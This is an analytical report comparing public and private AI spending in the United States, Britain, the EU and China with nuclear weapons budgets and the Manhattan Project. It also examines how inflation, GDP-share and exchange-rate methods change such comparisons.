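Developers also keep moving to more expensive models. Sacra lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at five times the price of the smaller Sonnet 5.5 for the same amount of text. Anthropic's spending on compute grew almost fivefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Because prices fell 13-fold, that spending could in principle have supported about sixty times as much AI use at the previous year's level of capability. Instead, Anthropic used most of its compute in the first half of 2026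 for research.

Nuclear weapons stay useful for longer than frontier AI models. The fifty-year-old Minuteman III still works even though newer missiles exist, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead within months, and people may be able to run an equally capable model on a home computer within about a year. A government that only wants a particular capability can therefore save a lot of money by waiting. One that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep paying for new models, and their price has so far risen every year.

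## What governments budget for AI and how they justify the sums

Most governments budget far less for AI than the leading companies spend. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, while Britain plans to spend up to £2 billion on public computing between 2025 and 2030. The Pentagon has asked for much more, including $46 billion for AI infrastructure, but Congress has not approved the request.

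Official announcements of AI funding often mix money a legislature has approved with money a department has only requested. They may also include money from existing programmes and investment that companies have promised. Only the approved money is comparable with what a country spends on nuclear weapons.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and wants to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform, so researchers can use AI to make discoveries faster. In the order, Trump compared the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it has far less funding than the Manhattan Project had.

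According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the department has awarded $320 million to develop the platform and invited applications for another $294 million for work on particular scientific problems. Most of this comes from the department's regular budget, including money for work that its Office of Science was already funding. Some comes from a 2025 budget act that gave the department $150 million for civilian science with AI and $115 million for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for American warheads.

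For 2027 the Department of Energy requested $1.2 billion for a new office to run the Genesis Mission. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* shows no earlier funding for this office. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate committee instead proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. By late November Congress had not passed a final bill, and the department was still operating at 2026 funding levels.

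Even the full $1.2 billion would have added little to the Department of Energy's overall science spending, because in the same request the department asked for $1.1 billion less for its Office of Science than the office received in 2026.

The department also publishes a "crosscut", a table that adds up AI spending across all its offices.

| Department of Energy AI spending, $ million | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
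|---|---|---|---|
| New AI and quantum office | – | – | 1,200 |
| Office of Science | 274 | 373 | 370 |
| NNSA | 176 | 283 | 225 |
| Other offices | 319 | 234 | 174 |
| Total | 769 | 889 | 1,969 |

Without the new office, the department's AI spending would fall by 13% in 2027. The later totals are slightly too low because the Department of Energy had not yet worked out how much ARPA-E, its agency for high-risk energy research, would spend on AI. ARPA-E's AI spending was $118 million in 2025. About a quarter of the 2026 total, $220 million, pays for AI in nuclear weapons work, so a comparison of AI and nuclear budgets would count that money on both sides.

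Wilkinson reports much larger commitments to the Genesis Mission, with more than $5 billion from about 15 federal agencies and $2.5 billion from companies. The $5 billion has no stated period, and some of it may be existing money, as with the awards that IFP describes. The companies are contributing compute, access to their models and other help in kind, so the value of their share depends partly on the prices they charge. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

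### The Pentagon's request for 2027

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for 2027. It wanted $350 billion of this through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. All the large new AI sums are in the $350 billion, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

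| Request for 2027 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Sovereign AI infrastructure | 46.0 |
| AI-enabled deterrence (details classified) | 2.4 |
| Other AI projects | 0.5 |
| Drones and defences against drones | 53.6 |

The first three lines come to $48.9 billion, but published accounts of the request give different figures. Defence Blog, a military news site, reports a $4.2 billion line in the procurement budget that had no funding in 2025 or 2026 and appears to be part of the $46 billion. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, gives $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control together. It also describes the $46 billion as a multi-year effort, so treating it as a yearly budget would overstate the Pentagon's planned annual spending.

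At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, $46 billion would pay for about 1.2 gigawatts of data centres. The Pentagon would probably get less, because it also wants regional centres abroad and portable computing units for troops in the field.

Most of the $53.6 billion for drones is for things other than AI. It includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems and encourage their manufacturers to expand, $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. Only $4.5 billion, or 8%, is for the software and controls that let autonomous machines work together. Counting the full sum as AI spending would therefore overstate it, just as including the whole cost of the B-29 would overstate the cost of the atomic bomb.

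Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the group responsible for the drone programme received $225.9 million in 2026. Its request for 2027 is about 240 times as much, at $54.6 billion, including $1 billion from the regular budget. That comparison overstates the growth in military autonomy because the Pentagon had already requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems of all kinds in 2026, most of it outside this group.

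Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said reconciliation would give the Pentagon more time to spend the money and suited one-off increases and fast-changing technology. The last point is a good reason to use it for AI, since a department that commits to particular chips years in advance may get poor value. But the plan depends on Congress passing a separate bill, and Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported in June that senators responsible for spending bills doubted it would pass.

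In November the Senate Appropriations Committee drafted a defence bill that moved nearly $69 billion of proposed reconciliation spending into the regular budget. Its summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, shows an extra $3 billion for the drone group, which had sought $54.6 billion. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that progress requires steady yearly increases and that "one-time infusions of cash" alone will not achieve it. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the senators made a similar complaint about Golden Dome, the planned missile defence system.

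### Britain's overlapping announcements

Britain has announced two overlapping totals of about £2 billion each. In June 2025 the government's spending review allocated about £2 billion to AI over four years, roughly half of it for computing, according to Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025). A month later the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £2 billion by 2030 for public computing alone. Both totals include roughly £1 billion for the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers that researchers and companies can share.

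The department plans to expand that resource twentyfold by 2030. Spending will rise gradually to more than £300 million in 2029, which makes sense when each pound buys more computing every year. The roadmap also includes up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. It will replace an older machine and run conventional scientific simulations as well as AI, so only part of its cost is new spending on AI.

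In 2023 a Conservative government promised £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Labour shelved the plan after winning the 2024 election, saying that its predecessor had never set aside the money. In 2025 it promised up to £750 million for the project. In June 2026 ministers announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware, which again included £750 million for the Edinburgh supercomputer.

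In *UK pumps money into sovereign AI*, Blackman describes the 2026 machine as an AI supercomputer that will open by 2030. The machine in the roadmap was due in 2027 and was mainly meant to replace the existing national service. They could be two machines, or one project with a new design and a later date. If they are the same project, only about £350 million of the £1.1 billion is additional.

The rest of the hardware plan includes £150 million for an investment fund, £120 million to help chip companies develop new products, and smaller sums for training and a testing laboratory. The investment fund buys stakes in companies, so the government may recover some or all of the £150 million.

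Britain also has a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million. CMS's *From strategy to spend* (2026) describes the unit's first grants programme, which funds valuable datasets and automated laboratories, as modest in scale. Through its Sovereign AI programme, the government also backs Lumen Sovereign, a model that the British company Cosine is developing by further training an existing model. The project's computing budget is 500,000 chip-hours, worth about $1 million at $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek used more than five times as many chip-hours to train V3.

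### Public money and private promises

The largest figures that governments announce tend to include private investment.

| Programme | Public money | Private money announced alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion from federal agencies | $2.5 billion, largely in kind |
| British public computing | Up to £2 billion | £44 billion for data centres in the previous year |
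| British hardware plan | £1.1 billion | About £3.75 billion from AMD and Nebius |
| European Union's InvestAI | €50 billion | €150 billion |

By January 2026 the British total for private investment had grown to £68 billion pledged over the previous year, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which bases the figure on the technology department's own analysis. A pledge can count towards such a total long before a company starts building, and the company may later change its plans. Private data centres could still benefit Britain, but their owners decide what to run on them.

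The European Commission launched InvestAI in February 2025, aiming to raise €200 billion. Investors and companies had already pledged €150 billion of that. The Commission said its own contribution would initially come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which funds research, and the Digital Europe Programme. Much of the remaining €50 billion is therefore probably not new money. CMS describes the money from those two programmes as additional to InvestAI, but adding it to the InvestAI total could count some of it twice.

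South Korea has a much larger public AI budget than Britain. Its government proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for 2026, roughly three times the previous year's sum. The total includes money for training workers and bringing AI into factories and public services as well as for buying chips, so it covers more than most of the British figures. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so a country can evidently have a large AI budget without having an arsenal of comparable cost.

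In the Gulf, much of the money comes from state-owned investors. MGX, the Emirati fund that helped launch Stargate, expects to profit from its investments, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns an AI company, Humain. Unlike a ministry's research grant, a stake in a foreign data centre is an asset that a fund can later sell. The British roadmap lists the United Arab Emirates with the United States and Canada as countries that have committed billions of dollars to public computing, but it gives no yearly figures.

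China does not publish a total for public spending on AI. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the government would account for about 400 billion yuan ($56 billion) of China's capital expenditure on AI that year, roughly four times ICAN's estimate of what China spends on nuclear weapons. However, the bank's figure probably includes spending by local governments and state-backed investment funds as well as the central budget. Chinese public investment may be very large, but the figure is too uncertain to compare directly with British or French budgets.

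### The reasons governments give

Governments usually justify AI spending by what they need to do rather than by what weapons cost. The Department of Energy says the Genesis Mission should double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The Pentagon argues that its units buy AI chips separately, in small, disconnected clusters, and that buying them centrally would save money. Those savings might justify pooling the existing purchases, but they don't explain why the total should be $46 billion.

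Britain's case begins with a shortage. The roadmap's authors found that researchers were asking for more computing time than public machines could provide, and that most of the machines would reach the end of their lives within eighteen months. The government has not tried to match the largest builders. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China" on data centres, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

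Since June 2026, governments outside the United States have had another reason to spend on AI. That month the American government ordered a leading developer to obtain licences before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew the models worldwide. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The paper argues that depending on foreign models is a national security risk, though it also suggests that most states could not afford to train frontier models at the leaders' pace. The episode is good evidence that foreign access can disappear quickly, but it is little help in deciding how much a government should pay to avoid the problem, since a contract that guarantees access might cost much less than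 a model.

### How governments check the sums

A British department that wants to spend a large sum must normally write a business case under the Treasury's rules. It has to show that the spending is needed, that its proposal is better value than the alternatives, that suppliers can deliver it, that the department can afford it and that someone can manage it. The Treasury sets limits in a spending review, which is one reason British announcements often say "up to". The National Audit Office can later examine whether the money was well spent.

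AI is difficult to assess this way because both the price and the benefits change during the project. Officials writing a business case in 2025 for a machine that opens in 2030 have to predict the price of chips that have not yet been designed. Buying in phases reduces the risk from a wrong forecast, and the British plan to combine government supercomputers with rented cloud capacity should make it easier to adjust. Auditors also need a clear target to measure against. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors criticised the European Commission's AI investment targets as vague and noted that they had not changed since 2018.

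The US government has published little evidence to support its largest requests. In its case for a $1.2 billion office, the Department of Energy mentions "multiple" supercomputers but does not say how many or what each would cost. The Department of War justifies the $46 billion in a single paragraph of its overview, without giving the number of chips, the sites or a construction schedule. By contrast, the reviews required for Sentinel revealed its cost growth, though they did not prevent it.

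Nuclear programmes can also escape close scrutiny, especially when their money comes through reconciliation. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Defense Spending Rises by More Than 17 Percent* (2026) reports that the Navy planned to spend $2 billion in 2026 on a nuclear-armed cruise missile, up from $150 million the year before. The items in the Pentagon's explanation did not add up to $2 billion, and the work it described seemed likely to take several years. The weak justification for AI infrastructure may therefore stem as much from how the Pentagon wants to fund it as from AI itself.

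AI still has no counterpart to CBO's legally required nuclear estimate. The Department of Energy's crosscut is the nearest equivalent among these budget documents, but it covers only one department and one year ahead, with no allowance for cost growth. If Congress passed a reconciliation bill, CBO would estimate its effect on the federal budget. CBO would judge how quickly the Pentagon would spend the $46 billion, but not whether that sum would pay for the infrastructure the Pentagon wants.

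A longer projection would be useful because AI hardware quickly wears out or becomes obsolete. In Epoch AI's model of a data centre, servers and networks make up 63% of the up-front cost and last about five years. If the Pentagon divided its $46 billion in the same way, it would spend about $29 billion on equipment that it would need to replace in the early 2030s. The same amount of computing would probably cost less by then, but a military that wanted to keep up with the frontier might have to spend more. A request for one-off money does not show Congress this replacement cost.

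The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) would find AI costs harder to project than submarine costs. It can estimate the cost of a submarine in 2034 from a production schedule, but nobody has a reliable schedule for the AI chips the government will want that year. CBO could still project the running and replacement costs of facilities that Congress has already approved, and give a range for other AI spending.

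### AI and nuclear budgets side by side

The American budget requests for 2027 contain the figures needed to compare spending on AI and nuclear weapons, but do not make the comparison. The Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) lists $71.4 billion for nuclear forces and $53.6 billion for drones on separate slides. The executive order for the Genesis Mission invoked the Manhattan Project to convey urgency, and the British roadmap compares its plans with the computing investments of other countries and cloud companies.

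The Department of Energy's budget offers the closest comparison, because it pays for both AI and nuclear warheads. The department says its 2027 request of $53.9 billion includes $32.8 billion for the NNSA, 29% more than in 2026, excluding reconciliation money. The NNSA request is 27 times the request for the department's new AI office. Congress funds the department's warhead and AI work through the same spending bill, so the two compete directly for money. The separate defence bill funds most military AI and most missiles, submarines and bombers.

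Official comparisons of defence spending also depend on the measure used. The Senate Appropriations Committee describes its proposed 2027 defence budget as the largest in American history in real terms. It also points out that the budget equals only 3.22% of GDP, well below the Cold War average. Supporters of a large AI programme could likewise make it look modest by expressing its cost as a share of GDP.

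The table below compares public AI funding with ICAN's estimates of nuclear weapons spending in 2025, except in the second row, which uses the American budget request.

| Country | Public AI money, $ billion a year | Nuclear weapons, $ billion a year | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, approved | At least 1.1 (2026) | 69.2 | AI: a minimum from two budgets. Nuclear: mostly official |
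| United States, requested for 2027 | 51 | Up to 104 | Requests only; much of the AI money covers several years |
| Britain | 0.7–1.0 | 12.6 | AI: spending limits averaged over time. Nuclear: official accounts, adjusted |
| France | About 0.3 | 7.7 | AI: a rough average since 2018. Nuclear: official budget |
| China | No official total | 13.5 | Nuclear: an assumed share of estimated military spending |

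The approved American figure is the sum of the Department of Energy's $889 million for AI and the drone group's $226 million. It omits research agencies such as the National Science Foundation and AI inside other military programmes, so the true total is higher. Even ten times this figure would be only about a sixth of nuclear spending.

The requested AI figure combines the Pentagon's $48.9 billion with the Department of Energy's $2 billion. The nuclear figure combines the Pentagon's $71.4 billion with the NNSA's $32.8 billion, some of which pays for naval reactors and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. On that basis, AI would cost about half as much as nuclear weapons. Including all $54.6 billion for the drone group would raise the AI total to about $105 billion, close to the nuclear total of about $104 billion, but most of the added money would buy drones, defences and logistics.

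The lower British figure spreads £2 billion for computing over five years and the Sovereign AI Unit's £500 million over four. The higher figure adds the whole 2026 hardware plan, assuming that none of it repeats earlier promises. On either figure, Britain spends at least twelve times as much on nuclear weapons as on these AI programmes. Using actual spending instead of spending limits would probably widen the gap, since departments need permission to exceed the limits and may well spend less.

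France's AI figure is an annual average based on the government's total of about €2.5 billion for its national strategy since 2018. It leaves out most military AI and may be well below current spending because it averages over so many years. But France would have to spend more than twenty times that average to match its nuclear budget, so the nuclear budget would still be larger even if the AI figure were moderately wrong. For China, it is unclear which is larger. The central government spends less on AI than on nuclear weapons if it pays for only a tenth of the investment that Bank of America attributed to the state, but about twice as much if it pays for half.

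## How analysts put the two costs on one scale

Budgets from the same few years need little conversion, but the Manhattan Project ended eighty years ago, in a much smaller economy. To compare it with AI, analysts have to restate its $2 billion in today's money and choose which AI spending to count. The result depends heavily on how they do both. Under one set of choices, the most expensive known training run cost about 1/760 as much as the Manhattan Project, while under another, four AI companies spend 43 times as much as the project did.

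### Consumer prices or share of GDP

Analysts usually multiply the old cost by the rise in consumer prices. Tunguz, in *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, uses this method to convert a cost of about $2 billion into $36 billion in 2025 dollars. Including all the spending in 1946 would bring the result closer to $40 billion.

Consumer price indexes track what households buy. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, prefers an index of prices across the whole economy because the Manhattan Project was a large capital project and "atomic bombs are not really consumer goods". He is right in principle, but the choice of index makes little difference. Stine used an economy-wide index and got $22 billion in 2008 dollars, or roughly $33 billion today. Wellerstein later used an index of production workers' pay, because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in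 2012 dollars. Consumer prices would have given about $24 billion.

Scaling by share of GDP makes a much bigger difference. Dividing each year's portion of the project's $2.2 billion by that year's GDP and adding the results gives about 1.0% of one year's output. American GDP was about $30.5 trillion in 2025, so the same share would be $305 billion, more than eight times the consumer-price figure. Economic growth explains nearly all of the gap, since the United States now produces roughly eight times as much as in 1945 after inflation. GDP scaling therefore greatly overstates what the same plants would cost to build now.

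GDP shares also magnify mistakes about dates. In *Has EUV development cost more than the Manhattan Project?*, Hutcheson (2010) compared the project with the development of a new chip-making technology. He put the Manhattan Project's cost at $31.6 billion by consumer prices and $281 billion by share of GDP, both in 2010 dollars, but he treated the $2 billion as money spent in 1940, before the project began. Starting from 1944 lowers the consumer-price figure by a fifth, to about $25 billion. It lowers the GDP-share figure by more than half, to about $130 billion, because US GDP, before adjusting for inflation, more than doubled between those years.

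The GDP-scaled figure also rises every year, even without new information about the bomb. In 2020, Levin and Maas converted the peak share of 0.4% of GDP into about $80 billion a year. In 2025, Berg and Ho converted the same share into $122 billion.

### The peak year or the whole programme

In 1944, its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project cost about $915 million. That gives four defensible figures for its cost in today's money.

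| Manhattan Project, $ billion today | Consumer prices | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Peak year | 17 | 122 |
| Whole programme | 36 | 305 |

Analysts sometimes mix up total cost and peak-year cost. Tunguz ranks American megaprojects by their share of GDP in their peak year and puts the Manhattan Project at 0.9%, ahead of Apollo at 0.7%. But his 0.9% is the whole programme's cost divided by 1945 GDP. The project's peak-year share was 0.4%, which would put it below Apollo. His Apollo figure also seems to cover all of NASA. Stine counts more narrowly and puts both programmes at 0.4%.

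The same problem affects comparisons with older investment booms. Tunguz estimates that railway investment peaked at 6.0% of GDP in 1870, while Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft of a paper on AI finance gives an average of 2.4% for 1865 to 1890. The later version, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), projects that American AI infrastructure investment will average 3.63% of GDP from 2025 to 2032. That would be above the railways' average share of GDP but below their peak. The projection has changed considerably. The March draft gave 2.8%, and a press report this year gave 3.2%.

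Analysts have almost no figures for the total cost of AI development. Fitzgerald puts the lifetime capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at over $2 trillion, but that includes two decades of spending on warehouses and search engines. Yearly AI spending is easier to find, and the natural comparison is with spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year.

*Atomic Audit* counted $5.5 trillion in spending on the whole American arsenal from 1940 to 1996. That is about $11 trillion today when adjusted for consumer prices, and several times more when scaled by share of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion in spending on AI over eight years. If he is right, the AI buildout will cost nearly as much as 57 years of the arsenal when adjusted for consumer prices, but far less when scaled by share of GDP.

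### One model, one company or a whole industry

The table divides four kinds of AI spending by the four figures for the Manhattan Project.

| AI spending | Whole programme, prices ($36 billion) | Peak year, prices ($17 billion) | Whole programme, GDP share ($305 billion) | Peak year, GDP share ($122 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive known training run, $0.4 billion | 1/90 | 1/42 | 1/760 | 1/305 |
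| OpenAI's total costs in 2025, $34 billion | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Amazon's capital expenditure in 2026, $220 billion | 6 | 13 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Four companies' capital expenditure in 2026, $730 billion | 20 | 43 | 2.4 | 6 |

The ratio changes by a factor of up to 18 along a row, where the price index varies, and about 1,800-fold down a column, where the definition of "AI" varies. The choice of price index therefore matters little until the analyst has said what "AI" includes.

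Part of the difference between the rows comes from accounting. The $0.4 billion is an amortised cost, while most of the Manhattan Project's money was spent on buying plants. Buying the AI hardware would cost ten to a hundred times as much by Cottier and colleagues' ratio, or $4 billion to $40 billion. The upper figure is slightly more than the cost of the Manhattan Project adjusted for consumer prices. The project's $2 billion also includes unsuccessful work, so a developer's yearly research budget is a better match for it than the cost of any single training run.

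The total in the bottom row is too broad, because the four companies build data centres abroad as well as at home and some of the $730 billion has nothing to do with AI. Van Nieuwerburgh gets an even broader total, more than $800 billion for 2026, by adding Oracle, and TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* quotes a forecast of $2.5 trillion for all AI spending that year. That forecast probably includes software and services, and it may count the same dollar more than once when a customer pays a software firm, which rents computing from a cloud company, which buys chips.

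For the industry as a whole, the most defensible of these ratios is 6, because it compares a single year's spending on each and allows for the growth of the economy. Epoch AI's narrower estimate of American investment in AI data centres and hardware, 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, would lower the ratio to 3.5. *America's $1T AI Gamble*, from the economics newsletter Apricitas, describes the boom as "vastly exceeding" the Manhattan and Apollo projects as a share of the economy, and it does exceed both on either estimate.

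### Public money and the federal budget

Taxpayers paid for the whole Manhattan Project, while investors, lenders and customers pay for most frontier AI. Comparing only public money reverses the result. The American government has approved at least $1.1 billion for AI in 2026. Even ten times that amount would be less than a tenth of the $122 billion that matches spending on the bomb in its peak year.

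For public money, a share of the federal budget is often more useful than a share of GDP, because it shows what the government gave up elsewhere. At its peak, the Manhattan Project accounted for 1.0% of federal spending. The federal government spent about $7 trillion in 2025, so the same share today would be $70 billion. That is well below the $122 billion equivalent based on GDP, because the wartime government spent about 40% of GDP and today's spends less than a quarter. The AI requests in the 2027 budget come to about $51 billion. Congress is unlikely to approve them all, and the agencies are unlikely to spend the money in a single year, but if both happened, federal AI spending would reach nearly three-quarters of the Manhattan Project's share of the budget.

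Apollo took 2.2% of federal spending at its peak, and the same share today would be about $154 billion. The Manhattan Project's peak year comes to $17 billion when adjusted for consumer prices. An official can therefore make a new AI programme look modest by comparing it with the Apollo figure, or extravagant by comparing it with the Manhattan Project figure.

### Exchange rates and the life of the assets

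Comparisons within the United States need no exchange rate, but comparisons with China depend heavily on which rate is used. Bank of America estimates Chinese government investment in AI in 2025 at 400 billion yuan, which is $56 billion at the market exchange rate. But a yuan buys about twice as much in China as its dollar value at that rate buys in the United States, so the sum is closer to $115 billion by local purchasing power. The Manhattan Project's spending in its peak year, scaled by GDP, is more than twice the $56 billion figure and nearly equal to the $115 billion figure.

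Whether to convert yuan at the exchange rate or by purchasing power depends on what the money bought. Chinese builders and engineers cost less than American ones, so purchasing power is the better guide for buildings and staff. The exchange rate is better for imported chips, which cost at least the world price. Comparing each programme with its own country's GDP avoids the need to choose. China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so the estimated public investment was about 0.3% of it, a little below the 0.4% of US GDP that the Manhattan Project took in 1944. However, the Bank of America estimate is shaky whichever method analysts use.

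Finally, analysts must decide how to compare assets that wear out at different speeds. If investors want a 7% return, $100 billion of servers that last five years must earn about $24 billion a year, while $100 billion of plant that lasts forty years must earn only $7.5 billion. For the same investment, AI hardware therefore costs about three times as much per year of use as the plant. A government that wanted to maintain the same server capacity for forty years would have to buy servers eight times, though probably at falling prices.

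The Army's plants lasted. Hanford's first reactor, for example, made plutonium until 1968. In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar notes that the railway, electricity and telecoms booms also left useful infrastructure after investors lost their money, but he doubts that the AI boom will. His doubt applies best to the chips, since the buildings and substations last much longer.

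### How big a training run would a national project buy?

In July 2025, Berg and Ho of Epoch AI used the Manhattan Project and Apollo to estimate the largest training run an American national project could carry out by the end of 2027. They said explicitly that they were neither recommending nor predicting such a project. They assumed a budget of $244 billion a year for three years, or 0.8% of GDP, the share that NASA's entire budget reached at its Apollo-era peak.

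| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | 0.8% of GDP | $244 billion |
| Part spent on hardware | 80% | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases | Each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, so multiply by 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Rated speed | 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second per dollar, as for Nvidia's H100 | 1.7 × 10^22 a second |
| Simpler arithmetic | 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit, which doubles the speed | 3.4 × 10^22 a second |
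| Actual speed | 40% of the rated speed | 1.4 × 10^22 a second |
| Length of the run | 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds | 1.2 × 10^29 operations |

The result is nearly 6,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4. A project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, at $122 billion a year, would fund half as much computation, about 6 × 10^28 operations.

Most of the assumptions are fairly safe. If each dollar bought 50% more computing every year, as Epoch AI more recently estimated, the run would grow to about 1.4 × 10^29 operations. If the developers needed the slower 16-bit arithmetic throughout, it would shrink by half. Neither change matters much, because the largest known run is hundreds of times smaller. The strongest assumption is that every chip bought over three years is used for a single run.

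Berg and Ho's second estimate was higher, at about 3 × 10^29. To get it, they projected Nvidia's revenue and assumed that the project would take over most of the AI hardware in the United States. They valued the existing stock at $99 billion and expected purchases of about $230 billion a year. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 lies between the two estimates.

Berg and Ho put the power needed at 7.4 gigawatts, which is probably too low. They multiplied the chips' rated power by the same 40% they used for computing speed, but chips draw a lot of power even while they wait for data. At the 75% that Cottier and colleagues assume, the site would need about 14 gigawatts. The extra power plants would add little to the total cost, since Berg and Ho priced 7.4 gigawatts of generating capacity at only $8 billion, but building them in time would be harder than paying for them.

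The cost also depends on whether analysts count all spending or only the hardware value used up in training. The project would spend $732 billion over three years, but the 100-day run would use up only about $40 billion of the hardware's value at the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues use. Reporters could accurately describe the same project as a $40 billion training run or a $732 billion programme.

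Private spending has since overtaken the whole budget. The four companies spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, according to Silicon Canals, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about equal to three years of spending on the Apollo-scale project. Not all of that is for AI, but funding no longer looks like the main obstacle.

Yet the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, is some 240 times smaller than the run in the calculation. The companies compete, and each divides its chips among experiments, customers and several models. They also have little reason to devote all their chips to one run, since Berg and Ho warn that developers need time for smaller tests before they scale up. A national project would therefore mainly concentrate computing power. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling American compute would by itself make the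 largest run four to five times bigger.

### "More than Apollo, the ISS, and the Manhattan Project combined"

TechRadar claimed in a headline that AI had consumed more money than the Manhattan Project, Apollo and the International Space Station combined. The article compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, but gives no figure for the space station. Al Jazeera's *Visualising AI spending* makes the same comparison with figures for all three projects, including $150 billion for the station.

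The claim is true when costs are adjusted by consumer prices. The three projects come to $436 billion, and AI investment was already almost four times as large by the end of 2024. But the comparison is rough, because the $1.6 trillion for AI, which comes from Stanford University's AI Index, is worldwide corporate investment, including takeovers and purchases of minority stakes. Counting takeovers overstates what AI has cost, since buying an existing AI company moves money between shareholders without building anything. The total also understates the cost by leaving out most of what companies such as Amazon and Alphabet spend on their own data centres.

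Share-of-GDP scaling makes the test much harder to pass.

| Project | Al Jazeera, $ billion in 2024 prices | Share of one year's American GDP | Same share today, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 36 | 1.0% | 305 |
| International Space Station | 150 | about 0.9% | 280 |
| Apollo | 250 | about 2.3% | 700 |
| Total | 436 | about 4.2% | 1,285 |

Each project's share is calculated by dividing each year's spending by that year's GDP and adding the results. The space station's share is the roughest, because it assumes that spending was the same every year and treats the full cost as if the United States had paid it all.

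The four companies' capital expenditure from 2024 to 2026 comes to about $1.4 trillion, slightly more than the $1.285 trillion total for the three projects. But that total uses NASA's lower figure for Apollo, $19.4 billion in the money of the time. With NASA's higher figure, $25.4 billion, Apollo alone would come to about $900 billion today, and the three projects together to nearly $1.5 trillion. The headline would then be true only if it also counted the many other firms building AI data centres. By share of GDP, AI and the three projects are roughly level.

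TechRadar notes that most of the AI money is private. The comparison conveys the size of the boom well, but it is poor evidence that governments or companies are spending too much. The three projects sold almost nothing, whereas cloud companies already rent out much of what they build.

### Large projects as limits on spending forecasts

Forecasters have also used the same projects to guess the most anyone would ever pay for AI. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers might be able to train an AI system capable of transforming the economy. She estimated how much computation the training would take, then how much someone would be willing to buy each year. She had to limit spending in the second estimate, because a cost that kept doubling would eventually exceed the whole economy.

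Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. On her numbers, it would reach that limit in the early 2040s and then grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. She cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo among the precedents for the 1% limit.

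Her starting point was close to what the most expensive known run of 2025 would have cost at rental prices, but her growth rate now looks much too low. That run's amortised cost was $400 million. If the cost of such runs multiplied by 3.5 each year, as Epoch AI estimates, it would reach 1% of American GDP, about $305 billion, around the end of 2030. If it only doubled each year, it would reach that level in about 2035.

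Neither extrapolation is a sensible forecast, because a run's cost includes only part of the value of its hardware. A 100-day run uses up about 9% of the value of its chips, so a $305 billion run would need about $3.5 trillion of hardware, or more than a tenth of American GDP. A limit of 1% of GDP would therefore stop growth years earlier if it applied to the purchase of the hardware rather than the cost of the run.

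The historical precedents also support the 1% limit only loosely. Neither project took more than about 0.4% of GDP in any year, so Cotra's limit is two and a half times the peak. Scott Alexander's essay on her report puts the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.5%, which he converts to about $100 billion. He expected the economy to be about twice as large by 2040, so Google or a few billionaires might be able to pay that much by then. Amazon's capital expenditure is already more than twice that amount, but it covers equipment for the whole company rather than a single training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which reports on a forecasting tournament, found that skilled forecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on willingness to spend.

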